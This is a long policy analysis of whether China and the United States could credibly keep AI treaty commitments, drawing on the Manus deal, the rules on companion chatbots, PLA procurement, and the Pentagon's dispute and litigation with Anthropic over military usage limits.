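The CAC and the army answer to the same few leaders at the top of the Party. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about how AI treaties might fail, claims that Chinese regulators normally serve political or industrial interests. It cites the power sector, where attempts at independent regulation failed in the early 2000s, and Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma. In 2020 the securities regulator blocked Ant's stock market listing at the last minute. According to the post, central authorities prompted the decision because Ma's public criticism of financial regulation had alarmed them.

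The Ant case is good evidence that leaders can use a regulator against a company. It is weaker evidence that the regulator had no views of its own, since it might have had sound financial reasons to stop a huge lender from listing. The post's claim that capture is the norm also needs more than two examples.

China's industry ministry wants the AI industry to grow, while the Ministry of State Security wants tighter control of risks and provinces want investment. Central instructions often weaken as they pass to lower levels of government. According to the China Media Project, the economic goals of companies and provincial governments often override safety concerns, even though Xi has called for a balance between the two. The State Council has added to the pressure by setting a target of 70 percent AI penetration of society and the economy within two years.

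Rivalry of this kind could still help China keep a promise. If one PLA command secretly broke a limit that Xi wanted to honour, the security ministry or the CAC would have a motive to tell him. But they would tell him in private, and they could do nothing about a breach that he had approved.

China's leaders also have their own reasons for restraint. The LessWrong post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that the Party would benefit from making frontier companies write and follow safety policies, because a global catastrophe would hurt China's rulers too. Doing so would also make Beijing's appeals for international cooperation more believable. The argument is persuasive for accidents and loss of control, but company safety policies would not cover the PLA.

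### Who could expose a breach

Wang compares who influences AI policy in the United States and China. In the United States, courts, companies, journalists, campaign groups and local communities push against one another and against the federal government. In China, experts may give advice and citizens may complain online within the state's limits, but Wang finds no sources of pressure independent of the state. She attributes this to the government under Xi, which has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers, leaving few people who could turn a private worry about AI into a lawsuit or a campaign.

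One of her examples is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and more recently warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Company founders have faced similar pressure. Jack Ma disappeared from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, which they eventually blocked.

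Wang also warns against reading public enthusiasm for AI as consent. In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States, but censorship removes much of the criticism that Chinese respondents would otherwise see. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) describes Beijing's plans for global AI governance as similarly centred on the state, with an emphasis on sovereignty and cooperation between states and little attention to anyone else.

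Wang concludes that Washington should not mistake Beijing's stated priorities for everything Chinese people care about. The sceptics go further and infer that nobody in China would catch the state breaking a promise. Wang's examples concern surveillance and business rather than secret training runs, but the inference is reasonable. If a professor loses her account for warning about an identity system, an engineer who revealed a secret PLA project could expect much worse.

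Domestic scrutiny could determine whether a state complies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that foreign intelligence would discover a quarter of secret breaches, and that domestic journalists and whistleblowers would independently discover a quarter as well. Together they would catch about 44 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375). If a state gains 10 from cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below one third. A state watched by both groups would therefore do better to comply, while an otherwise identical state whose citizens cannot speak would do better to cheat, because only foreign intelligence could catch it.

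Chinese experts have nevertheless influenced policy. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues traces the country's AI safety association to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. Its best-known backers, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, worked for years as "policy entrepreneurs" before it launched. Wang concedes that Beijing can move quickly against chatbots that foster emotional dependence. She also mentions a court ruling against a company that fired an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job.

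In these cases insiders persuaded the state to adopt a policy, or the state held a company to a rule. None involved anyone in China holding the state to a rule it wanted to escape. Experts like Yao might persuade Beijing to make a promise about frontier AI and might privately warn its leaders against breaking it, but they could not safely make a breach public.

Foreigners can do some of this work. Much of what the public knows about the PLA's use of AI comes from researchers in Washington who read papers, patents and purchasing notices that Chinese institutions had published. So exposure does not always depend on a free press in China. But those institutions had broken no promise and had less reason to hide their work. The purchasing requests that Probasco and colleagues studied have already gone offline, and an army that was breaking an agreement would be unlikely to advertise publicly for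 bids.

### How models, chips and people reach the army

Models are the easiest part of civilian AI to transfer to military use. In October 2024, China's military asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network where it could adapt them, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

Access to chips can be transferred almost as easily without being noticed. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that in May 2025 asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. These chips are subject to American export controls. In July 2024 another unit asked for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia chips. Renting computing time is especially hard to observe because the machines don't move.

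The evidence on staff is the thinnest. People linked to a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026, according to IANS, but the House committees do not say what the visitors discussed. Remler notes that firms without declared state ownership make up about 70 percent of the suppliers in Georgetown's data on PLA contracts, and suggests that China's AI developers are therefore increasingly involved in military-civil fusion. This inference is weak, because the vendors that McFaul and colleagues describe do not include the frontier developers. Remler's better example is Beihang University, which does research for the PLA and has filed patents that use DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions.

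None of this requires a Chinese developer or the fusion policy. Anyone can download an open-weight model from any country, and a closed model's answers can be used to train other systems. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. A government whose companies publish strong models cannot keep them from its own army or anyone else's. The ease of copying published models is therefore a poor reason to trust Beijing less than other governments.

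If Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models, as it has reportedly considered, but the PLA kept its own access, the PLA would have models its rivals lacked. Outsiders could also no longer test those models to find out how capable they were.

The transfer may also be slower than the sceptics suggest. Copying a model is quick, but Remler himself concedes that "practical friction" slows military adoption. The PLA has to connect new models to old software and data, persuade commanders to trust them, and make them work under jamming. Remler considers these engineering and bureaucratic problems that the PLA can overcome, and he expects the earliest effects in cyber operations. That is plausible because a network attack doesn't require fitting a model into a missile or drone. A secret transfer could therefore undermine a promise about cyber operations sooner than promises about other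 military uses.

### What Chinese officials answer

Chinese officials and companies mostly respond to the charge that the companies serve the army. After the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as military companies, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct mistakes after US adds Alibaba, BYD*, 2026). Alibaba said it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy and hinted at legal action, and Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company baseless (News Ghana, *China Protests US Military Blacklisting of Alibaba, Baidu*). Beijing responds to complaints about the copying of American models by accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism".

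Even if these denials are true, they do not answer the sceptics' main point, which is about the state. A statement by Xi comes closer to answering it. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

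The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). If Bessent is right, Xi has made a promise that his own army would have to keep, so Beijing is at least willing to discuss limits on more than its companies. But Xinhua's account of Xi's words does not mention military decisions, and a leader who later wanted more freedom could cite that vaguer version.

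### A training run that the army wants finished

Suppose Beijing has agreed with Washington to cap the size of training runs and has assigned the CAC to enforce the limit. A private laboratory is two-thirds of the way through a run that exceeds the cap. The CAC tells the laboratory to stop, but a PLA command that wants the model for cyber operations tells it to finish.

The CAC would need new powers even to give the order, because today's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exclude models in development. A military command with a contract might also claim that the laboratory's servers were part of a "military network", which the Cybersecurity Law does not define, and that the run was therefore outside the CAC's authority.

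The laboratory could not risk offending either side. It needs the CAC's approval to launch its products, and it might depend on officials friendly to the army for money or computing power. Its engineers would probably pause the run and ask for instructions. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the engineers could resume within hours if their instructions changed.

If the staffs of the CAC and the PLA could not settle the matter, it would go to the Party commissions that Xi chairs. He would have to weigh the model's value against the consequences of Washington finding out and his own fear of the technology.

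Junior officials might prefer not to ask him. They could record the run as several smaller ones, each below the cap, or move it to a military computing centre. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the model | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC's order stands | The laboratory stops training | No new model, and less electricity use unless other work fills the data centre |
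| The army gets its way | The laboratory finishes training in secret | No new model, and steady electricity use |
| Officials move the run | The PLA finishes training on its own servers | No new model, and electricity use that may fall at one site and rise at another |

In all three cases the public would see a laboratory that had released nothing. Foreign intelligence agencies might notice the electricity use or a shipment of chips, or learn of the work from an engineer, but power use alone would prove little because a large data centre runs many jobs at once. The CAC could publish its order and invite foreign inspectors to the laboratory. If officials had moved the training run elsewhere, the inspectors would find idle machines and a company that had complied with the order, while the PLA finished training the model.

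## The case that party control makes Chinese restraint more credible

If the CAC and an army command gave a laboratory opposite orders, Xi could settle the matter and expect both to fall in line. Sceptics worry about which order he would choose. The case for trusting Beijing starts from the same fact, because a leader whose orders stick can also make restraint stick:

1. The Party can order any company in China to stop what it is doing.
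2. It has given such orders when the economic cost was heavy.
3. Its leaders fear any technology that escapes their control, in the army as well as in the economy.
4. Chinese companies cannot lobby an order away, fight it in an independent court or escape it by moving abroad.

Therefore, once the leadership decides on restraint, the country will carry it out.

If China's leaders sincerely promised restraint, the Party's power over companies would make those companies more likely to comply. Only the leaders' own fear of the technology makes it more likely that they would be sincere.

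### Five orders and what they protected

Officials have overruled large technology companies many times since 2020. The table lists five well-known cases.

| Date | What officials did | Money at stake | What they were protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Halted the share sale of Ant Group | $35 billion | The financial system, and their authority over it |
| April 2021 | Fined Alibaba for pressing merchants to sell only on its sites | 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) | Competition between platforms |
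| July 2022 | Fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, for breaking data laws | 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) | Personal data and national security |
| April 2026 | Ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI company it had bought | About $2 billion | Technology that a rival would have acquired |
| July 2026 | Brought in rules on human-like AI, ahead of which ByteDance and Alibaba closed popular features | No published figure | Children, and adults who might become dependent |

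Ant was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 at a valuation of roughly $310 billion. It would have been worth more than any of China's four big state-owned banks (McGregor 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*). Two days earlier, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, which Hackett (2020), in *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial's record-setting IPO*, described as the biggest public share sale ever attempted. The exchange said that agencies had called in Jack Ma for "supervisory interviews" and mentioned a "significant change" in the regulatory environment (Chen and Frost, Bloomberg).

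The order looked like punishment for Ma's criticism of the regulators, but they also had a financial reason to act. Ant's own licensed lending subsidiaries had supplied only 2 percent of the credit balance, according to Sixth Tone, so other lenders would presumably have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Online lending brought in 39.4 percent of Ant's revenue in the first half of 2020, and regulators had drafted a rule that would probably have crippled that business. Wounded pride and financial prudence were both reasons to stop the sale, so it is impossible to tell from this case which was decisive.

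The campaign that followed lasted more than two years, according to the South China Morning Post, and officials justified it as a fight against the "disorderly expansion of capital". The CAC, which imposed the fine on Didi, had opened an investigation within days of the company's 2021 listing in New York. Didi later left the exchange.

The campaign is good evidence that the Party can stop companies and will accept losses to do so. But the losses fell mainly on private shareholders. According to Zhang (2024) in *High Wire*, a study of how China regulates its technology companies, the private sector retreated and the state advanced as a result. The campaign also steered investors away from consumer businesses and towards the technologies China needs to overtake the United States. A limit on frontier AI would require the Party to hold back one of those technologies, so its willingness to hurt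 an online lender is weak evidence that it would accept such a limit.

Regulators had also left the platforms alone for years before 2020. According to an interview with Zhang in The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, the Commerce Ministry avoided examining mergers that involved a legally doubtful ownership structure, and the big platforms became very powerful as a result. The interviewer also cites her view that regulators have been lax on AI to give Chinese firms an advantage over American and European ones. Zhang describes the system as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. The volatility matters to a foreign government because the same few people can start and end a campaign, so strict enforcement one year is weak evidence of strict enforcement the next.

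### A company that moved abroad

Manus is the best test so far of whether an AI company can escape the Chinese government's control. Its founders started the company in Beijing in 2022 and in March 2025 released an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. They moved the headquarters to Singapore that July. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

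The NDRC, the economic planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March 2026. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Neither man faced criminal charges. On 27 April the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the purchase, which had already closed.

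At the time, even someone briefed on the decision doubted that it would have much effect. This person called the order a warning to other companies and a source of leverage before Xi's summit with Trump, since "it's hard to unwind a done deal", according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, which draws on the Financial Times. But the parties did unwind the deal. Most of the earlier investors, the largest of which was Tencent, arranged to buy Manus back at about the price Meta had paid, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, a Portuguese summary of Financial Times reporting. The American venture fund Benchmark did not take part. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

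In IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Duncan Clark, a consultant who once advised Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". That supports the claim that Chinese companies cannot escape party control by moving abroad. But Manus still had affiliates registered in China, and its founders went to Beijing when officials called them. A founder with no family, staff or assets in China might have stayed in Singapore and ignored the summons.

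The Manus case is much weaker evidence of restraint. Officials wanted to keep the company's technology away from an American buyer, Meta, and they succeeded. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, an article in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, 联合早报, cites someone close to the deal as saying that Chinese capital now dominates the company's ownership. Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, told the paper that Beijing had objected to Meta, not to Manus's business.

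The cost was also smaller than it first looked. On 8 October 2026 Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. According to the newspaper's sources, officials had by then lifted the travel bans. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research organisation, warned against comparing a paper valuation with a cash sale. She also pointed out that Manus has no large model of its own and makes money by applying other companies' models.

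### What happened to the chatbot companions

The rules on human-like AI are the closest Beijing has come to making its largest AI companies withdraw a popular product. Five government bodies, led by the CAC, published the final text in April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. ByteDance told users of Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, that its AI character creation feature would close on 15 July. Alibaba scheduled Qwen's human-like agents to close on 10 July and its other agents on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Tencent had closed its own version in June.

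The companies went further than the rules required. The rules exempt customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no lasting emotional interaction, but Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, reported that the platforms withdrew useful tools along with the virtual boyfriends. They acted before officials had published detailed standards, according to the business news outlet Yicai. The companies faced a serious threat of enforcement. App stores must check that a human-like service has completed its security assessment, and can reject or remove one that breaks the rules. Regulators in Shanghai had just removed more than 14,000 agents in a separate campaign, including some that "undressed" people in photographs.

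This habit of doing more than the rules demand would help China keep a promise on frontier AI. A laboratory unsure whether a training run exceeded a limit would probably stay well below it.

The same episode also shows how a company can comply in one app and carry on in another. Doubao's notice sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app where they could still create companions. The companies may not have minded the shutdown much. Chats with invented characters use a lot of computing power and earn little, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, Ma and Zhang (2026) quoted an internet commentator who also thought the companies were partly cutting spending on unprofitable products.

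The rules mainly aimed to protect users, especially minors. Companies may no longer offer children virtual partners or relatives, and must get a parent's consent before offering other human-like services to anyone under 14. These protections are sensible, but they don't restrict any tool that the army or the police wanted to use.

### Fear of losing control and fear of falling behind

In all five cases, the state restricted someone else. Other governments need some reason to think China's leaders fear powerful AI as a threat to themselves in order to believe the state would restrict itself.

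Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 to make sure that AI was "safe, reliable and controllable", and he used the same words with the Politburo in April 2025. He repeated the idea to Trump in Shenzhen.

These statements are easy to misread because the Chinese word for "controllable" (可控) has more than one use. In his speech at the April 2025 meeting, Xi used it for AI that people can govern, but he also called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. RAND connects the second use with self-reliance. The concern there is that the American government could cut off the supply of chips.

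China's leaders have a particular reason to fear machines that act without orders, because the Party's rule rests on its command of the army. Software that chose its own targets, or widened a conflict without Beijing's approval, would take decisions about war away from the Party. Xi can dismiss a general who disobeys him, but he would have no comparable way to remove a program already running on thousands of military computers.

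PLA researchers have more practical worries. Some have complained about DeepSeek's rash advice and unpredictable delays, and they were probably sincere, since they were addressing colleagues and not trying to reassure a foreign audience. But engineers usually try to improve a model that gives rash advice. The complaints could slow the army's use of AI for a few years without making it want to give AI up.

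Distrust can also encourage the use of AI. The PLA seems to want decision-support software partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement, and a leader who distrusts both his generals and AI might still choose AI over his generals, at least for advice.

Even a leader who was truly afraid of AI might refuse to stop, because he could be more afraid of falling behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he values a very powerful model at 20 while the United States is building one too. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model will escape control and do damage of 100, his expected loss is 10, so he will build it despite his fear. He would stop of his own accord only if he thought the chance was above one in five.

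Suppose he is sure that the United States has stopped. If he mainly wanted to avoid falling behind, the model is now worth much less to him, perhaps 5, and his fear of losing control is enough to make him stop too. But if he wants to dominate, the model is worth more, perhaps 30, because nobody else would have one, and the same fear would not stop him from developing it in secret.

The leadership appears to prefer industrial uses of AI to a race to superhuman AI. This fits the cautious leader better than the ambitious one, but only loosely. Wang notes that the government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025, Xi urged officials to mobilise national resources to spread AI through the economy. None of this suggests that the leadership would accept second place for the sake of safety. Xi's public statements would be compatible with an agreement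 that also bound the United States, but they give little reason to expect China to stop alone.

China's lack of chips makes its willingness to restrain AI development harder to judge. Its AI companies complain of a shortage of computing power, caused partly by American export controls. A promise to keep training runs below a level they could barely reach would be easy to make. It would be a better test of willingness once Chinese chipmakers had caught up, because keeping it would then require a real sacrifice.

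### Where orders from the top get lost

Even in civilian matters, local officials do not always carry out what the leadership decides. They win promotion through growth, investment and prestige, so they have reason to protect companies that bring these to their area. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in the steel-producing province of Hebei and in neighbouring Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. They changed their behaviour only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

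AI companies appeal to local officials for the same reasons. Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up state-backed AI laboratories, and Anhui province treats iFlytek as a local champion. A city that had paid for a data centre might help its laboratory mislabel a forbidden training run. Beijing could again send inspectors, who would have far fewer frontier laboratories to visit than steel mills. The pollution campaign suggests that central orders eventually work if leaders care enough to check.

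Companies also have more influence than the argument implies. They cannot campaign openly against the Party, but the CAC softened its generative AI rules after a 2023 consultation. Some companies have also argued against the rules on human-like AI, warning that rigid requirements would hold back innovation, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Developers would have even more reason to press for exceptions if the limit applied to their best models, and the industry ministry might take their side.

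The army is a harder problem. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and accused them of crimes involving very large sums of money. In January 2026 it announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's other vice-chairman.

Supporters of the argument can say that a leader who removes both of his deputies is plainly in charge. But Xi had appointed both men, and if the accusations are true, officers at the very top had deceived him for years. Officers who can hide bribes could also hide a computing cluster, particularly if they thought the results would please him. The accusations may instead be a cover for political quarrels, in which case the purges reveal little about how well Xi can see what his commanders are doing.

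Even if everyone obeyed the party perfectly, the sceptics' main objection would remain, because a party that can make everyone stop can also make them start again. James I could also make his officials obey, but that did not reassure his lenders.

### Competence in place of independence

A more modest version of the case is that China will not have an independent AI regulator, but an agreement does not need one because a regulator needs competence and openness more than independence. China's civil nuclear regulators work under Party-led ministries and still deal with international inspectors, and an AI treaty could aim for a similar arrangement.

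The reasoning is sound but incomplete. People want a regulator to be independent because they cannot see everything it does and must trust it to report honestly. Outsiders who can check for themselves need less of that trust. A competent regulator that answered to Xi could catch a laboratory that was cheating him, and foreign inspectors could check the regulator's work. Demanding real independence would probably end the negotiations, because it would require the Party to give up part of its control over the state.

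Of the two requirements, competence is easier to meet. The CAC has tested what chatbots say for years, but no rule yet requires it to test models for catastrophic risks. Scientists at Shanghai AI Lab know how to run such tests, and the government could quickly assign them to the regulator. It could also make the Party committees that already exist inside many technology companies responsible for reporting breaches of a limit on training. A committee secretary would learn of a forbidden training run much sooner than a foreign intelligence agency would.

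But he would report it to the Party, which helps only if the Party did not order the run. Openness is meant to cover runs the Party did order, but it depends on the state's consent. Beijing might let inspectors into Alibaba's data centres but keep them off military bases, and the argument that competence matters more than independence includes no way to get them onto a base.

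## Whether the conflict of interest is peculiar to China

American regulators also work for a president who commands the armed forces, and those forces buy AI from companies the government is supposed to regulate. If this double role alone made a government's promises worthless, that would apply to American promises too. The United States would also be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors onto its military bases.

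The comparison depends on whether the state gains military power from commercial AI, whether its AI rules exempt military use, whether a company can refuse the army, and whether anyone outside the executive can expose or stop a breach.

### What the American military gets from commercial AI

In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to bring advanced AI into national security work. Anthropic's two-year award was worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Asia Times, citing a Congressional Research Service report, gives $200 million as the total for all four companies, but the total was probably higher because the court gives that ceiling for Anthropic alone.

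The maximum value of Anthropic's contract with the US military is more than a third of the $535.5 million that the PLA disclosed for all its AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The comparison is rough, because it compares a maximum with agreed prices and both militaries also buy in secret. But American frontier developers are on record as selling directly to the military, while the PLA suppliers that the Georgetown researchers described included no frontier developer.

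American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov. Claude became the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model, used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. American forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the war with Iran, a targeting system that included Claude helped them find and strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to an analyst cited by Asia Times. Her figure is for the whole system, so Claude's contribution is unclear. The public evidence on DeepSeek and the PLA consists mostly of purchase requests, trials and research papers.

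President Trump has been open about wanting to keep this advantage. In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese officials talk more about restraint, but a country that is behind gains more from a joint halt than the country ahead does. The difference may reflect the two countries' positions in the race as much as their intentions.

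### Military exemptions in American and European rules

China's AI rules cover only services offered to the public. American and European rules have a different scope, but they do not cover most military AI either.

| Rules | What they leave out | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Generative AI not offered to the public in mainland China | The audience |
| White House budget office, Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | AI used as part of a national security system | The kind of system |
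| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The purpose |

The American memorandum requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it and to monitor it afterwards, but it exempts national security systems, including those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and as part of a weapon. The requirements therefore cover AI used to decide on benefits but not AI used by a military unit to choose targets.

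The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers private contractors as well as defence ministries, but it ends when somebody uses the system for another purpose. If a police force took over an army's surveillance software, the Act would apply. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks when they put those models on the EU market, even if some of their customers are armies. China has no binding equivalent, but that is a gap in its rules for civilian developers and is separate from the military exemption.

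The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The PLA has published nothing as specific. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. In January 2026, in a memorandum section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

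On 29 September 2026, three days after the remark about brakes, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024, the accord is voluntary and consists of commitments by the companies, and neither document limits the military. Four days before the signing, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

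### What happened when a company refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its remaining limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The limits were already loose, since the military version of the terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

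The two prohibitions were only clauses in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change or switch off a copy the military had already installed.

The Pentagon objected that elected leaders and their officers answer for military operations, and a supplier does not. Commanders need to know that a tool will work when they give a lawful order. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly points to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The objection is reasonable and would justify buying from another supplier.

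Hegseth went much further on 24 February 2026, when he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

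The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day in March. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the wording of those laws led the courts to opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
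| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | For Anthropic on almost all its claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Blocks the wider federal ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

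In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. Two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

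The Washington majority decided that a restriction trained into a model counts as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

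The two courts appear to disagree about the technology because they considered different stages of it. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use. By then the government had dropped its claim to the contrary, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The Washington majority relied on what Anthropic could train into later versions. That reasoning would apply to any developer, since all of them train their own updates.

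Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those exclusions are broader than the two prohibitions in the court record.

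Refusing has been expensive for Anthropic but has not ruined it. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed the figure. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. Anthropic's executives have remained free to travel and criticise the government, unlike the founders of Manus.

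Anthropic's refusal did much less to restrain the military. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws.

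### Who can expose a breach, and who can stop one

The court cases revealed much that the government would not otherwise have published. Lin's order quotes emails between Amodei and Michael, describes the meeting with Hegseth, and cites internal messages from a dozen agencies carrying out Trump's order. She could compare Michael's sworn statements with one another, and she pointed out that the government had dropped its most alarming claim within a week.

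Many outsiders took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity to support a competitor. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, joined them in October. They wrote that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the appeals court judge who dissented, was appointed by a Republican president. In China, by contrast, the law professor Lao Dongyan lost her social media account for criticising a government plan.

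Exposing the government's conduct did not necessarily stop it. Lin blocked the punishment of Anthropic, but neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. In April, the appeals court refused Anthropic's request to suspend the exclusion until it ruled, declining to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A breach of an AI treaty would probably happen under similar pressure.

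Congress did even less in the dispute. The military procurement statute requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees and explain the risk. Hegseth sent letters, but they did not describe the milder measures he had considered. Congress could still write Anthropic's two limits into law, whereas China's legislature could not impose such limits on the PLA against the Party's wishes.

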